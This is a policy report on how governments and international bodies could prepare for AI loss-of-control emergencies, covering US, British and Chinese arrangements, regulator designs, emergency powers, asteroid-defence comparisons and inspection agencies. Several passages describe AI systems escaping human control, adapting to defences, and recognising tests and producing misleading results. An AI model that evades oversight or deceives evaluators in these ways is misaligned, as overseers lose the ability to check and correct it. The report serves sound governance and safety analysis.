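The Department of Commerce has a small centre that tests advanced AI models and can do so before their public release. It began 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that officials had renegotiated them.

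Testing a model shortly before public release is useful, but it leaves out the period when the model runs only inside the company that made it. The main cause of the Hugging Face breach was an unreleased research model, so such a test would have come too late.

In August, weeks after the breach, the White House finalised a framework, voluntary for companies, for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In September the government had still not published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not judge whether the tests were any good.

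By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story, describes the centre as a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research.

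A direct line to the White House could save hours in an emergency, but in ordinary times it makes it easier for politicians to pressure the people doing the tests. Without published research, outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes senior officials competing for control of AI policy and argues for writing CAISI into law. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do this and slightly increase CAISI's funding. This would make it harder for a future administration to close CAISI, but it would still need legal powers to block a model.

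The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* suggests that the centre should lead much of the work on model security, access controls and incident reporting. Incident reports required under California's law currently go to the state's emergency office. The Federation also wants the government to track signs of rising AI capability and decide in advance how to respond to them. For example, evidence that AI had begun to automate AI research could require officials to review the safeguards at every leading company.

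### Britain

In Britain, the Cabinet Office runs the national risk assessment and coordinates planning across departments. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for AI policy and keeps its own register of AI risks, including loss of control. The department's AI Security Institute studies what advanced models can do. In a crisis involving several departments, ministers and officials would normally meet in COBR, the government's emergency committee.

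A parliamentary question in February 2026 asked how the government coordinated its preparations across departments for a loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, replied on 5 March that many experts took the possibility seriously. He said the institute was studying abilities that could help AI evade human control, and how likely models were to act against their instructions. It was also distributing up to £27 million for alignment research through the Alignment Project, a funding consortium. He added that the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps.

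Narayan was asked who would coordinate preparations for a loss of control, but he named no committee, plan or lead official. Instead, he described research that might make a loss of control less likely. Britain may still have arrangements, since the government keeps some of its security planning secret, but a hospital manager or a cloud company could not learn from his answer whom to call.

The technology department would presumably be the lead department for this risk, since it has the experts. But it has much less experience of running a national emergency, and an escaped AI system could quickly cause problems for banks, hospitals, power companies and the police. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found the lead-department system unsuitable for emergencies that affect the whole of society, and in 2024 it recommended that the Cabinet Office lead the preparations for them. A severe loss of control of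 AI would fit that description at least as well as a pandemic does. The technology department would then supply the expertise, and the two departments would need to agree beforehand on when the Cabinet Office takes over.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers strong legal powers, but only when an emergency is happening or about to happen. They can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to energy, money or communications. They could probably use these powers to order a British data centre to shut down. The Act would not let them stop a company from training a model that might become dangerous next year, and it does not apply to computers abroad.

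### China

Of the three countries, only China mentions AI by name in its national emergency plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how the country's policy developed. In December 2024, a national standards committee, TC260, released a draft guide to emergencies involving generative AI. The new National Emergency Response Plan, issued in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". In April, President Xi Jinping called for AI early warning and emergency response systems, and TC260 issued the final guide in September.

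Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and TC260 applied the same four phases to AI. In its guide, TC260 sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and asks companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the emergency plan that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, but the listing alone is weak evidence for that, because the incidents in TC260's guide include ordinary cyberattacks and tampering with models. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is clearer evidence, because it names loss of human control as a risk and its 2025 update made preventing that loss a principle. But the framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore.

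The power to give orders comes from more general laws. The Emergency Response Law allows authorities to close sites, restrict the use of equipment, requisition property and halt business activities that could worsen the harm. The Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council, China's cabinet, to approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. These powers seem to cover most steps in a serious containment effort, including disconnecting groups of data centres. But legislators did not write them with escaped AI models in mind, so officials would have to work out how they apply.

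China can also keep some models off the market. Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI models that could influence public opinion, and pass a security assessment, before offering them to the public. The assessment covers "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability, among other things. A model could pass it and still be capable of evading its developer's control. As in the United States, the check would not apply to a model that runs only inside the company.

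In early 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that anyone could download, spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete their emails and important business data. The authorities acted fast, but they were dealing with visible software in offices they already controlled. Responding to an AI system that hid from its operators would be much harder.

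One weakness of the Chinese arrangements is the regulator's lack of independence. A legal scholar cited by Zhang and colleagues points out that the state is at once policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator. Officials who have spent public money on a company may hesitate to shut down its best model. Outsiders also have little information about the risks, since only three of 13 Chinese developers in one survey had published the results of their risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, and to make every developer of advanced models set capability thresholds and plan safeguards for each threshold. They compare these measures to building codes that require fire resistance, which they consider more important than fire escapes.

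### Four designs

These arrangements draw on four kinds of institution. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would handle existential risk from AI.

| | Power to stop a hazard beforehand | Knowledge of AI | Independence from developers | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency agency | Very little | Low | High | Days to a few years |
| Security body | Usually through other agencies | Good on foreign threats, mixed on safety | Mixed, since armed forces and spies buy AI | Months to years |
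| Safety regulator | High if companies need a licence | High if it can pay for experts | At risk if it borrows staff and evidence from companies | The life of each system |
| Office for extreme risks | None without a special law | Broad but shallow | High | Decades |

An emergency agency such as FEMA is the natural choice for looking after people during a long blackout, because it has contacts in every region and practice at getting organisations to work together. Those strengths matter after something has gone wrong, which would be too late if people had permanently lost control of AI. FEMA should be part of the plan, but there is little reason to put it in charge of preventing an AI catastrophe.

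The proposal for a security body comes from a meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and company representatives in the US Capitol in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants found the government's efforts fragmented and too focused on existing systems. One of the options the Federation drew from the discussion is a coordination hub based partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Congress established that centre in 2004, after the intelligence agencies failed to combine what they knew before the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI emergency could involve the same problem, because the developer, the cloud company and the victim might each hold part of the evidence.

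A hub copied exactly from the counterterrorism centre would have a serious gap, though, because the law forbids the centre's head to direct operations. The hub could warn that a model had escaped, but someone else would have to order the cloud company to suspend the account. Security agencies may also want the most capable models for themselves, and they are used to keeping their findings secret. Both tendencies would make it harder for the public to know whether the hub was doing its job.

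Of the four bodies, only a safety regulator prevents accidents by refusing permission as part of its ordinary work. An operator needs a licence to start a nuclear reactor, so it has to make its case before the danger exists. The same rule for the most capable AI systems would have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

Regulators can also fail when they promote the industry they oversee or rely on it for safety checks. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The current American centre for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has both words in its name. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would probably depend on companies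 even more, because so many of the experts work for them. It would need salaries high enough to recruit some of those experts, the right to run its own tests, and no duty to help the industry grow.

An office for extreme risks could compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and keep looking decades ahead while other agencies dealt with immediate disasters such as floods. NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office is a good example of what such an office can achieve. It oversees the search for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 NASA tested a defence by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid and changing its orbit. The office has a clear task and money to carry it out, whereas an office that only wrote reports about AI would be easy to ignore. Its job is also politically easier than an AI office's would be, because no company profits from asteroids.

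Such an office would work better as a check on other bodies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to advise the government on preparing for whole-society emergencies and assess its readiness. Such a body could run the unannounced drills and publish the results, which the agencies being tested have little reason to do themselves.

The power to stop a hazard beforehand should count for most in choosing a responsible body, because nobody can correct a mistake after an existential catastrophe. That favours a regulator with authority over the few companies that build the most capable systems. It should be able to suspend a model briefly on its own authority, so that containment does not have to wait for officials to decide whether there is an emergency. If the model was already spreading beyond one company, the government's central crisis staff would take over and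 the regulator would advise them. Countries that see little chance of a sudden loss of control could reasonably start with a smaller body, such as a testing centre with legal access to unreleased models.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The most ambitious American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

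A full department would have far more power to stop a hazard beforehand than any other body under discussion in Washington. It could also afford more experts than a tiny testing centre. But it would be less independent than it sounds, because a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time, and a president who wanted to win a race with China could appoint one who agreed. A commission whose members serve fixed terms would have somewhat more protection.

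The list of precursor traits is the hardest part to get right. According to a headline in Reason, the bill would make existing AI illegal. If so, the department would spend its first years deciding which ordinary products to exempt, and people would lose the benefits of systems that pose no threat to humanity. But a list that was too narrow would miss the dangerous systems, and companies could design around it.

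In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Arvind Narayanan, who opposes most restrictions of this kind, also prefers regulating fully automated AI research to limiting computing power, so the narrower ban might attract wider support. It would still need an agency with skilled inspectors, because automated research takes place inside companies and nobody could enforce the ban by inspecting their products.

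### The danger of emergency powers

A body powerful enough to stop a dangerous AI project could also abuse that power. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) warns that governments often use a threat to take powers they would not otherwise get, which it calls the "Stomp Reflex", and that the fear of extinction could justify almost anything. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, and its provisions still underpin much of the American surveillance network. Nuclear weapons led the United States to let the president alone order an attack that could kill tens of millions of people. They also led to unprecedented military secrecy, which in Cremer and Kemp's view did little to stop the weapons from spreading.

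They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity and size. This is suggestive, but governments that use such powers more may also be worse at rescuing people for other reasons. Their broader point agrees with Quarantelli's finding that people seldom panic, so officials should be wary of claims that only strict control can keep order.

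Researchers can add to the danger. Cremer and Kemp criticise Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which he considers how humanity might survive inventing something that would destroy civilisation by default. One of his answers is to make everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor so they could send police when necessary. Bostrom adds that in some scenarios this system would have to exist before the invention did. Cremer and Kemp reply that large technology companies, armed forces and powerful states are the main creators of such hazards and often control the surveillance as well.

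If only a few companies can build the most dangerous AI systems, a government can inspect those companies and leave everyone else alone. This works less well as cheaper models catch up and people can run them at home, which is a reason to set rules while there are still few companies to inspect.

Cremer and Kemp think researchers have been too quick to dismiss bans and moratoriums. They point to a 1976 treaty against using weather modification in war, which seems to have held back further research. A ban on dangerous AI would still raise the problem of power, since somebody would have to enforce it, but they would use that power on developers instead of the whole population.

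As a safeguard, Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to help decide which risks are worth running. Governments could survey the public and put major proposals to citizens' assemblies, whose members hear evidence and debate it before reaching a view. Cremer and Kemp argue that the public is often more cautious than governments about catastrophic risks, and that a varied group makes fewer mistakes than a small circle of similar experts. Assemblies on climate change, for instance, have recommended far-reaching policies.

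An assembly cannot meet in the first hour of an emergency, and elected politicians do not always restrain emergency powers in the first weeks. The US Senate approved the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1 about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Democratic control would work better if citizens and legislators decided on emergency powers beforehand, when they had time to debate them and were not afraid.

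Britain's Civil Contingencies Act could be a model for some of those rules. Its emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. A law on AI emergencies could also require officials to publish their reasons once the danger has passed, and let a court review any order. One official could safely have the power to close a data centre for a day, because the operator can usually restart it the next morning. Cutting off a region's power or keeping control of its networks for months does much more lasting harm, and should need the agreement of people whom that official cannot dismiss.

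## What would states have to arrange together?

No government can close a data centre in another country, so even a strong AI law leaves a country exposed to systems built abroad. Protection against extinction also benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others.

### Why each state spends too little

A country that pays to prevent a worldwide catastrophe bears the whole cost, but most of the people it protects live elsewhere. Suppose the world had 20 countries with 400 million people each, and a $100 billion programme would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. The programme would save 80,000 lives on average, worth $800 billion at $10 million per life. Each country's share of the benefit would be $40 billion, so none would pay for the programme alone.

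The countries could share the cost, with each paying $5 billion for protection worth $40 billion to it. But suppose each $5 billion buys a twentieth of the risk reduction. A country that didn't pay would save $5 billion, and its own people would lose protection worth only $2 billion, although the world as a whole would lose $40 billion. Every country would therefore have a reason not to pay, whatever the others did.

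If a government counts only its own citizens, it will pay for a measure when

s × B > C

Here B is the benefit to the world, C is the cost, and s is the country's share of the benefit. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if every life has the same value, a measure has to be worth about 24 times its cost before the United States would pay for it alone. Some measures pass this test, since Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives and still found their package worth its cost. Large countries are therefore likely to buy the cheapest protection and stop too early, while small ones buy almost none.

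It is even harder to get countries to hold back a profitable technology. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) describes slowing AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone benefits if everyone slows down, but a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Countries face the same problem, since one that refuses to slow down may build the dangerous system and also gives its rivals a reason to keep going.

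### Asteroid defence

Countries already plan together for one hazard that could cause human extinction, the impact of a large asteroid. The first task is to find the asteroids. NASA first aimed to find 90% of those near the Earth's orbit that are more than a kilometre wide, which are the most likely to threaten civilisation. It met that target in 2010, according to SciTechDaily. In 2005 Congress also gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that after 20 years astronomers had found only 44%, partly because many asteroids are dark and hard to see from the ground. NASA designed a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to reach 90% within a decade of launch.

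This record roughly fits the underinvestment argument. One rich country pays for much of the search, and it dealt with the worst danger first. Its search for smaller asteroids, which could destroy a city or a region, then took far longer than planned.

Two international groups, both recommended by a United Nations working group in 2013, coordinate work on asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network brings together observatories and research centres that track asteroids and calculate their paths. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), made up of 20 space agencies according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids*, would recommend how to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* sets out when each kind of work should start, as the two groups agreed in 2017.

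| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network issues a warning | above 1% | over 10 metres | any |
| Governments start planning on the ground | above 10% | over 20 metres | within 20 years |
| Space agencies start planning missions | above 1% | over 50 metres | within 50 years |

UN-SPIDER's *Near-Earth Objects* explains the 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late, and as a number the public can understand. Planning on the ground can wait for a higher probability because officials first need to know roughly where the asteroid would land. Space agencies need to start earlier, since a mission to study or deflect an asteroid takes years to prepare.

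### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes what followed. Three centres, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency and one in Italy, calculated the asteroid's path by independent methods. At first they put the chance of an impact in 2032 at about 0.05%. A month later, all three agreed that the chance had passed 1%.

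On 29 January, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued an alert, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). It gave a 1.3% chance that the asteroid would hit somewhere along a band from the eastern Pacific to South Asia, where it could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs told member states the next day, the first such notification outside an exercise.

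The probability rose to 3.1% on 18 February. On 24 February, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%. Better observations can cause such a rise and fall. Suppose an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 50 times as long as the Earth is wide, and the Earth lies on that line. The chance of a hit is about 2%. If better observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 4%. If the next observations shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing.

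By early February, the asteroid was above the 1% threshold for planning a mission, although its size was uncertain. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) met twice and decided that it was too early to recommend one, according to its website. It chose to wait until about the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view and astronomers would have all the data they could get for the time being. Borzych notes that the thresholds are only guidance and that waiting would have caused little delay.

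The procedure worked under some strain. Wildfires forced NASA's laboratory in California to shut down a server, and a new American administration, unfamiliar with the notification rules, took office. But YR4 was an easy test in other ways. It was about 60 metres wide, the impact would have been almost eight years away, and the danger disappeared before anyone had to decide which country would launch a mission or pay for it.

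### Where the comparison with AI fails

Astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact, and the three centres' first estimates for YR4 were within 20% of one another. Experts disagree far more about the risk from AI. If the network's 1% threshold applied to AI, the subject experts' median estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament would have triggered a warning, but the superforecasters' would not.

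Waiting also helps less with AI. SMPAG could wait because it knew when the asteroid would arrive and when better data would come in. With AI, by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma".

At least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed more than 500 observations of the asteroid YR4. No country had a reason to hide what it saw, because nobody builds asteroids or makes money from them. By contrast, an AI company's knowledge of its most capable model is a trade secret, and may be a military secret too. A country that reported a dangerous system could lose business, invite an attack on its data centres or show its rivals what was possible.

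A capable AI system might also adapt to people's defences, which an asteroid cannot do. The companies that build AI could adapt too, for instance by designing models that score just below a treaty limit.

One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but preventing harm from a dangerous AI system requires every country that could build one either to refrain or to keep it under control. Everyone's safety therefore depends largely on the most reluctant of those countries.

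Some of the asteroid procedure would still be useful. Governments agreed on thresholds years before they needed them, kept assessing the danger separate from responding to it, had one channel for reaching every country, and practised the procedure. For AI, the thresholds would have to be events that people can check, like the trigger for a national emergency plan, instead of probabilities.

### What exists for AI

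The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They assess evidence but do not recommend policies. In their preliminary report, published in July 2026, they wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. They also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

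The panel depends on governments accepting its judgement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political support. The panel started without the support of the United States, which voted against the members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026.

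The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI with companies and researchers. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first meeting's chairs found governments still divided over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The new chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to seek a common understanding of the priorities in time for a UN review in September 2027. Even if they succeed, governments will have agreed only on what to discuss and will still have to agree on what to do in an emergency.

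Outside the UN, the International AI Safety Report reviews the science for governments. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel. A network of national AI institutes, formed in 2024, lets government testers compare their methods. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China.

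UN disaster-reduction work covers AI only in principle. The framework governments agreed on in Sendai, Japan, in 2015 applies to man-made and technological hazards, which is broad enough to include an AI disaster, but it does not mention AI. *Near-Earth Object*, a detailed hazard profile of asteroids from the UN disaster office (UNDRR), describes the warning network and its thresholds. The office seems to have nothing comparable for loss of control of AI.

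Governments can therefore learn about the danger from AI and share what they know through several bodies, but none of these can inspect a company or order it to stop. There is also no AI equivalent of the notice that went to every UN member about asteroid 2024 YR4.

### The Venice statement

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed arrangements that would fill much of this gap at a three-day meeting in Venice, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue Lan, a governance expert at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also took part.

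IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) begins with emergency preparedness. Each state would give a domestic authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would then bring these authorities together to agree on a minimum set of measures. Developers would register their models and report incidents. The authorities would set "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response, and write a joint contingency plan for severe incidents.

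The scientists also proposed that developers submit a safety case before deploying any model above a stated capability threshold. The safety case would have to be a quantitative analysis that convinces the scientific community, and independent auditors would check it. This requirement is much stricter than current practice. Like a strict numerical limit on risk, it would for now keep the most dangerous systems out of use.

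Third, they proposed research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims without learning its secrets. They wanted funding for independent safety and verification research to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development.

The scientists suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance, which would help with the underinvestment problem. In the example of 20 countries, each could gain $3 billion by keeping its money, but it would do better to contribute if refusing cost it more than that in lost trade. The penalty works only if the countries imposing it are important customers, and it would be weakest against the United States and China, which matter most.

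The statement is not binding, and it was signed by scientists rather than diplomats, but it is useful evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on fairly specific measures. By December 2026, governments had adopted parts of the list domestically, such as incident reporting in California and model registration in China, but they had not created the international body or the joint plan.

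### An inspection agency

Several people have proposed going further, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need a similar agency for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems, restrict their use and require audits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the same year that he favoured the idea.

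States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declarations with visits, cameras, seals and samples. The agency cannot force a country to comply, but it reports violations to the UN Security Council. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Advanced computer chips, which only a few companies can make, are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%, so inspectors with access to those two countries could examine 90% of that computing power. An agency for AI would need the consent of far fewer governments at the start than the nuclear agency did.

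Barnett and Scher want states to be able to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. They call this ability an "Off Switch" and compare it with three alternatives. In the first, the United States races ahead with a national project and tries to control AI everywhere. In the second, governments continue to regulate companies lightly. In the third, countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage rival projects. The table shows how they rate the risks.

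| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harm such as global tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements and reflect their pessimism about superintelligence. The low ratings for a halt also depend on countries agreeing to one and enforcing it, which Barnett and Scher concede would be difficult. Their case for building the Off Switch is stronger than their case for using it, because a government that doubts the danger might still want the ability to stop if the evidence changed.

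### Could inspectors catch a violation?

Inspectors can measure enrichment from a sample of uranium, but they cannot tell what the chips in a data centre are computing by looking at them. The Venice group suggested audits, software that records how a model was trained, and devices built into the chips. These methods need more development, and the UN panel describes verification as an open challenge. Even with full access, inspectors might misjudge a model. The panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results.

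Time is another difficulty. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret project. If the project takes ten years, as a nuclear weapons programme might, the chance of catching it before it finishes is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If a secret AI project takes only one year, the chance is 30%. These numbers are invented, but they show why inspectors of AI would need to find violations much faster than nuclear inspectors do. Inspection would also get harder if researchers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips, because inspectors would have to watch smaller data centres too.

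This objection is strongest against a permanent ban that relies on inspection alone. A temporary agreement covering only the largest known data centres would be easier to check and could still slow the most dangerous work. Whether that would be enough depends on how far a secret project could get with chips outside the agreement.

### Rivalry and sovereignty

The most common political objection in Washington is that slowing American companies would help China. The same objection applies to the limits on AI ability that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 if Chinese companies do not adopt them. Companies have asked governments for help with this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for a coordinated framework to slow risky jumps in capability, according to Scribner.

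Official American statements make a world agency for AI unlikely. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The same week, President Trump proposed an AI-based system to verify compliance with the treaty against biological weapons. The administration therefore seems to object to international control of AI but not to international verification as such.

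China is more favourable to international institutions, though it wants to shape them. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) concludes that China hopes to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Two competing sets of institutions would be a poor way to manage a danger that either the United States or China could create.

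In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

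The essay and China's decision to include AI incidents in its national emergency plan both weaken the claim that Chinese leaders would never take the danger seriously. But the essay is not a commitment to slow down, and China would gain if such warnings persuaded only its rivals to do so.

Governments would also object to an international agency on grounds of sovereignty, because they would not want foreign inspectors in data centres that their armed forces and intelligence agencies share. But a system built in one country could kill people in all the others, who have no vote on whether to build it. An agency would mainly reduce the independence of the few countries that create the risk. It would give the great majority of states, which cannot build or even inspect the most capable models, more control over their own future.

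Governments already interfere with AI companies when they think national security requires it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and later allowed Mythos back in a limited form with added safeguards. An international agreement could leave this kind of enforcement to national authorities, and foreign inspectors would only have to check that each government had kept its promises.

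### What rivals could agree on first

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, while both were still building nuclear weapons. China and the United States could similarly agree to notify each other if a model above a stated capability threshold escapes its developer's control. Each would name an office staffed around the clock, and the two offices would practise together.

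Such an agreement would help with a problem from RAND's exercises, in which players could not tell whether they faced a Chinese attack or a rogue AI. A government that received an early warning would be less likely to mistake an escaped American model for an act of war. It could also start looking for copies of the model on its own computers.

The agreement would require no inspectors and reveal few secrets. A government might still hide an escape out of embarrassment or fear of retaliation, but that would be a serious risk. The escaped model could attack the other country, which might then trace the attack back to the government. The government might also be unable to shut down copies running there without the other country's help.

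Notification would not stop either country from building a system that nobody could contain. Preventing that requires limits that each side can verify, and researchers would have to develop the verification methods before political leaders were ready to use them. Governments could fund that work now without first agreeing on how likely extinction is or whether to halt AI development.
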